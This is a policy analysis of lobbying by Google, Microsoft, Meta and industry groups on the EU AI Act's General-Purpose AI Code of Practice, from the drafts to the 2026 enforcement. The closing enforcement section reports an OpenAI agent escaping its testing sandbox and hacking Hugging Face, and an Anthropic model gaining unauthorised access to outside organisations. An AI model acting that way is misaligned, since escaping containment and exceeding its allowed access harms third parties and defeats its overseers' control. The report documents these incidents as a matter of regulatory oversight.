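The groups said the Google and Microsoft papers they had seen were confidential. The German lobby register has public papers on the code from both companies, but these may not be the same documents. Two of Google's, the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and the one-page German-language *AI Act Code of Practice*, do not mention discrimination. The *Summary* asks for a list of risks that "can be effectively mitigated at the model level". That criterion would favour dropping discrimination if one believes it arises mainly in finished products.

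The register also contains Microsoft's papers on the second and third drafts. The later one, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, dates from after the change.

The groups also quote a paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and another that the employers' federation BusinessEurope sent to a Swedish ministry. Industry evidently lobbied on the code in Stockholm as well as Berlin.

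### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The groups also objected to the contractors who helped the AI Office run the process. Under a 2022 framework contract, the Commission had hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

All three had ties to model providers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant Copilot, and Wavestone received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, during the drafting. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself "a key partner" to companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year for access to its task forces and input on its research priorities.

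According to earlier reports, none of Wavestone's clients provided general-purpose AI models. This may have been literally true, if the French companies were its clients for the Copilot work. But Wavestone still had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft.

How much this mattered depends on what the contractors did. Insiders said the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications and collected questions for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. This task is more sensitive because each draft drew over 300 submissions, and the chairs may have relied on the summaries. The groups give no example of a slanted summary. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium performed, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

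Under EU financial rules, the Commission must reject a contractor if a conflicting interest "can affect or risk" its capacity to work impartially, even without proof of actual bias. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, was more cautious than the groups. He told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that ties to companies are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought these ties could still compromise the contractors and might be "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view" even though they were not illegal. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them, and whether the Commission had accepted them or made its own checks. The Commission had asked bidders to disclose conflicts of interest, but their answers are not publicly known.

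The groups said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), and turned to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who examines complaints about EU institutions. In their complaint of 4 June, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI, Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The groups wrote that in such a case "the Commission should reject the contract". Their position left little room for the discretion that Demmke had described.

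In 2020 the Ombudsman had already warned against awarding policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned. The warning probably concerned the case Keating describes in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*. The Commission had hired BlackRock, a large investment manager, for a study on banking regulation, and the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest.

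Anjinho does not seem to have published a decision on the complaint about the contractors. The complaint is not among the three open inquiries into AI listed in The Brussels Times' 2026 article *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One of the three concerns the code, but it arose from a different complaint. In that case, a Member of the European Parliament pointed to possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

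### The last weeks before publication

A more serious charge followed on 30 June 2025, ten days before the final code came out. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had been given bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". The provider workshops had been an announced part of the process, but showing a new draft to only some participants would have broken with how the AI Office handled the first three drafts.

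Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and retired in 2025, so he may have had good sources there. Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a non-profit that had signed the letter to Virkkunen. They do not name the companies, give the dates of the meetings, or cite a source for the claim about the text.

Torchio and Goodger offer partial support. Experts from the working groups told them that the Commission showed a distinct lack of transparency in the final months, beginning around the time of the third draft. But Torchio and Goodger do not mention exclusive access to a text, and for privileged access in general they cite the watchdogs' report. They also thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, whose staff the watchdogs had quoted. Much of the published criticism comes from this fairly small circle, which doesn't make it wrong but does mean that the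 publications are not independent of one another.

Nemitz and Oueslati also suggested why the Commission might have given the companies such access. They wrote that some in the EU had made signatures from big technology companies "the currency of the Code's success", which made a threat not to sign more powerful. A civil society representative had made a similar point to the watchdogs in April, saying that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could adopt the code without the companies' signatures and make it the official benchmark for compliance. This threat was weaker than they suggested, because it was unclear how "general validity" would affect companies that did not sign.

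## The final code and what followed, July 2025 to December 2026

The final code of 10 July 2025 met several of the industry's demands but refused the one that companies and associations had pressed hardest, which was to make external assessment optional. The text also became simpler. The third draft had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the measures compared here:

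| Demand | Final code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Optional external assessment | Required "in addition to internal model evaluations", with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | Refused |
| No checks on acquired datasets | No such measure | Met |
| Narrower rules on opt-outs | robots.txt, plus protocols that are standardised or "generally agreed" (Measure 1.3) | Partly met |
| Less disclosure | Documentation goes to the AI Office only "following a request" (transparency chapter) | Partly met |
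| No duties for finished AI systems | Companies must monitor the model in their own products (Measure 3.5) | Partly met |
| No reporting of near-misses | Only as part of a report on a serious incident, for example as "aggregate data on near misses" (Measure 9.2) | Mostly met |
| Discrimination off the mandatory list | "Non-discrimination" appears only among examples (Appendix 1.1) | Met |
| Harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | One of four "specified systemic risks" (Appendix 1.4) | Refused |

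The last column describes the text, not the reason for it. Discrimination, for instance, had already been dropped from the mandatory list in the third draft.

### Copyright, disclosure and incidents

On the day of publication, CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the copyright section had "worsened". It gave three examples of new measures that it said were outside the Act's remit, but two are weak. The second draft already contained complaint handling, and the "requirements" for search engines are only an encouragement to ensure that opting out of AI training does not harm a website in search results.

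CCIA Europe's third example, the "vague processes" for new opt-outs, is stronger. Besides robots.txt, signatories must follow other machine-readable opt-outs if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are widely used and the parties have generally agreed on them in talks organised at EU level. A company signing in 2025 could not know what those talks would produce. But the commitment is narrower than a duty to respect every opt-out a rightsholder might invent. Microsoft's request on this point, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, could be read as asking for either fewer accepted forms of opt-out or more.

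Rightsholders also gained from the final copyright chapter, which drops the word "efforts" that news publishers had attacked. Signatories now commit not to get around paywalls and to keep their crawlers off websites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale infringers. Rightsholders lost on acquired datasets. The final chapter drops even the third draft's weaker check and only notes that copyright law continues to apply to such material.

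The chairs protected trade secrets mainly by limiting who sees them. A provider keeps its documentation ready, and the AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose when it requests any. Companies must publish summaries of their safety documents only where needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive parts from the summaries. All other publication is voluntary.

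The AI Office still receives a full report on each model with systemic risk, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report includes a general outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Microsoft had also objected to describing unusual architecture, but the AI Office can ask for a "detailed description of the model's architecture".

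The final text is mixed on whether its rules extend to finished AI systems. A recital limits the safety chapter to models "and not AI systems", but under the same recital signatories are to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. Gathering information on breaches of a model's terms of use is now only an example of a monitoring method. However, a company that uses its model in its own products must monitor it there, a requirement Microsoft had specifically opposed.

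The chairs largely accepted Microsoft's objection to near-miss reporting, which was one of its better-founded ones. Near-misses now matter mainly inside companies, where they can be a reason to update a risk assessment. For serious incidents, the chairs turned the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

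Two smaller requests also succeeded. Microsoft had wanted to drop a separate assessment of each model, which was due four weeks after the provider notified the Commission, often before training was complete. In the final code, that deadline applies to the provider's general safety framework instead. Microsoft had also wanted to limit language testing to the languages a provider claims to support, and the final code does not require tests in particular languages.

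### The list of risks

The final code has four mandatory risk categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft had argued that manipulation depends on the finished product and that the Act already bans manipulative systems. The chairs kept manipulation on the list but limited it to the manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

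Discrimination stayed off the list of mandatory systemic risks, so the watchdogs' main example from April still holds for the final text. But the chairs tightened the procedure for considering it. Signatories must now list possible systemic risks under five headings, including fundamental rights, and draw on examples that include discrimination, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. They must describe this process to the AI Office. If a company concludes that one of these risks is systemic, it must set criteria for accepting it, as it does for the four mandatory risks.

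As in the third draft, though, the company makes the first judgement. It can leave out discrimination by finding that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, and the AI Office would then have to challenge that finding.

### External assessment in detail

Microsoft had proposed in April that the code merely encourage external assessment before release, and only when three conditions applied together. Each can be set beside what the chairs adopted:

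| Microsoft's condition | Final code |
|---|---|
| The model poses additional risks compared with existing ones | Exception for a "similarly safe or safer model" |
| The provider lacks the expertise to assess them | No equivalent |
| The provider can find qualified assessors | Exception if an early search for evaluators fails |

The missing equivalent in the middle row makes the most difference. If a company with a large evaluation team developed a model clearly better at cyberattacks than any it had released before, the final code would require it to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. Microsoft's amendment would not even have encouraged outside testing, because the company had the expertise itself.

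The exception for safer models is narrow. The company must compare its model with a reference model that either was on the market before the code came out or has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it more dangerous. It also needs enough information about the reference model, which the code presumes it has only for its own models and those it has complete access to. A rival's closed model would therefore rarely qualify, whereas the second draft had allowed comparison with models already on the EU market. The third draft already had a similar exception, so it was not a last-minute concession.

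A company that relies on a failed search for assessors must have started early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, the four weeks that the think tank interface had asked for. It can then release the model without outside testing, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company using either exception must justify it in its report to the AI Office. These rules address Microsoft's practical worry about the shortage of assessors without making outside testing optional.

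After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. Microsoft had asked for a more flexible arrangement that could include bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) or outside contributions to the company's own tests.

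It did better on qualifications. A PhD is now one of several "indicative" qualifications for a company's own teams, and three years of relevant work are enough. Outside evaluators need experience testing models and significant expertise in the relevant risk, but no particular degree.

CCIA Europe called the provisions on external evaluation "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". The provisions are detailed, but they are much closer to what interface wanted than to what Microsoft wanted. This counts against the view that the large companies got their way on everything important.

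### Who signed and who did not

CCIA Europe concluded that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and claimed that signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign. The second claim is doubtful, because non-signatories face extra work to prove compliance. AmCham EU does not seem to have commented on the final text.

Members of the European Parliament such as Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators on the Act, thought that providers had won important concessions, and they were right about acquired datasets, near-misses and discrimination. The chairs of the safety working groups wrote of "difficult trade-offs" but called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They wanted the Commission to review it about every two years and to keep the rules on systemic risk limited to the most advanced models. They had written the chapter for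 some 5 to 15 providers and feared that the Act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

Most of the companies that had complained about the drafts signed the final code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Apple, Meta and Hugging Face are not on the list. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently, so signing gave the companies a continuing channel to the regulator.

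Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote on 30 July 2025 that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The unredacted reports give some basis for the concern about trade secrets. There is less basis for the concern about approvals, because a signatory only has to deliver its report by the day of release. The AI Office can extend that deadline by up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

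Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. The Commission accepted the partial signature, but xAI has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, who had called the draft unworkable in February, wrote on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He did not name a particular measure. Meta had threatened to refuse before the third draft, and any concessions the chairs made to secure signatures, in that draft or the final text, did not change its position.

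### The campaign for delay and the Digital Omnibus

By the time the code appeared, much of the lobbying had shifted to the Act itself. In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause that would cover the duties for general-purpose models. CCIA Europe wrote a week later that "more time is needed", because the Commission had still not published its guidelines on who counts as a provider. The complaint was fair, since the duties were due to apply in three weeks. The Commission refused a pause, and the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned.

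In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which gave industry much of what it wanted on high-risk AI systems. The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Industry associations, including AmCham EU, had pushed for simplification throughout, but the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

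Model providers gained much less from the Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the version of Article 53 from that date still contains all four duties for model providers. The AI Office has since questioned companies about their duties under Article 55, so those remain as well. The Omnibus ended the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which may have made it slightly safer for a company like Meta to stay outside the code, but it did not reduce the company's duties under the Act.

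### Enforcement since August 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against model providers either. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, days before the deadline, OpenAI published an account of how its practices matched the code.

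Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began. In 2025, the chairs of the safety groups had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He took the requests to mean that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the code by then or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the code already serves as the benchmark for companies that rejected it.

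The questions covered subjects the companies had fought over. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that developers of the most advanced models were asked about security, how much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The recipients included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

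Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, though Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

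In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed that the AI Office sent requests but has not named the recipients. The Commission does not seem to have fined any model provider so far.

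Lawyers quickly raised with reporters the familiar objection that the Act exempts research, which would put incidents during testing outside its scope. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to managing risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to isolating models in sandboxes so that they cannot copy themselves out. If the lawyers are right, the code is stricter than the Act on the kind of failure that occurred, and the AI Office may find it hard to penalise a signatory for breaking a voluntary commitment not backed by a legal duty.
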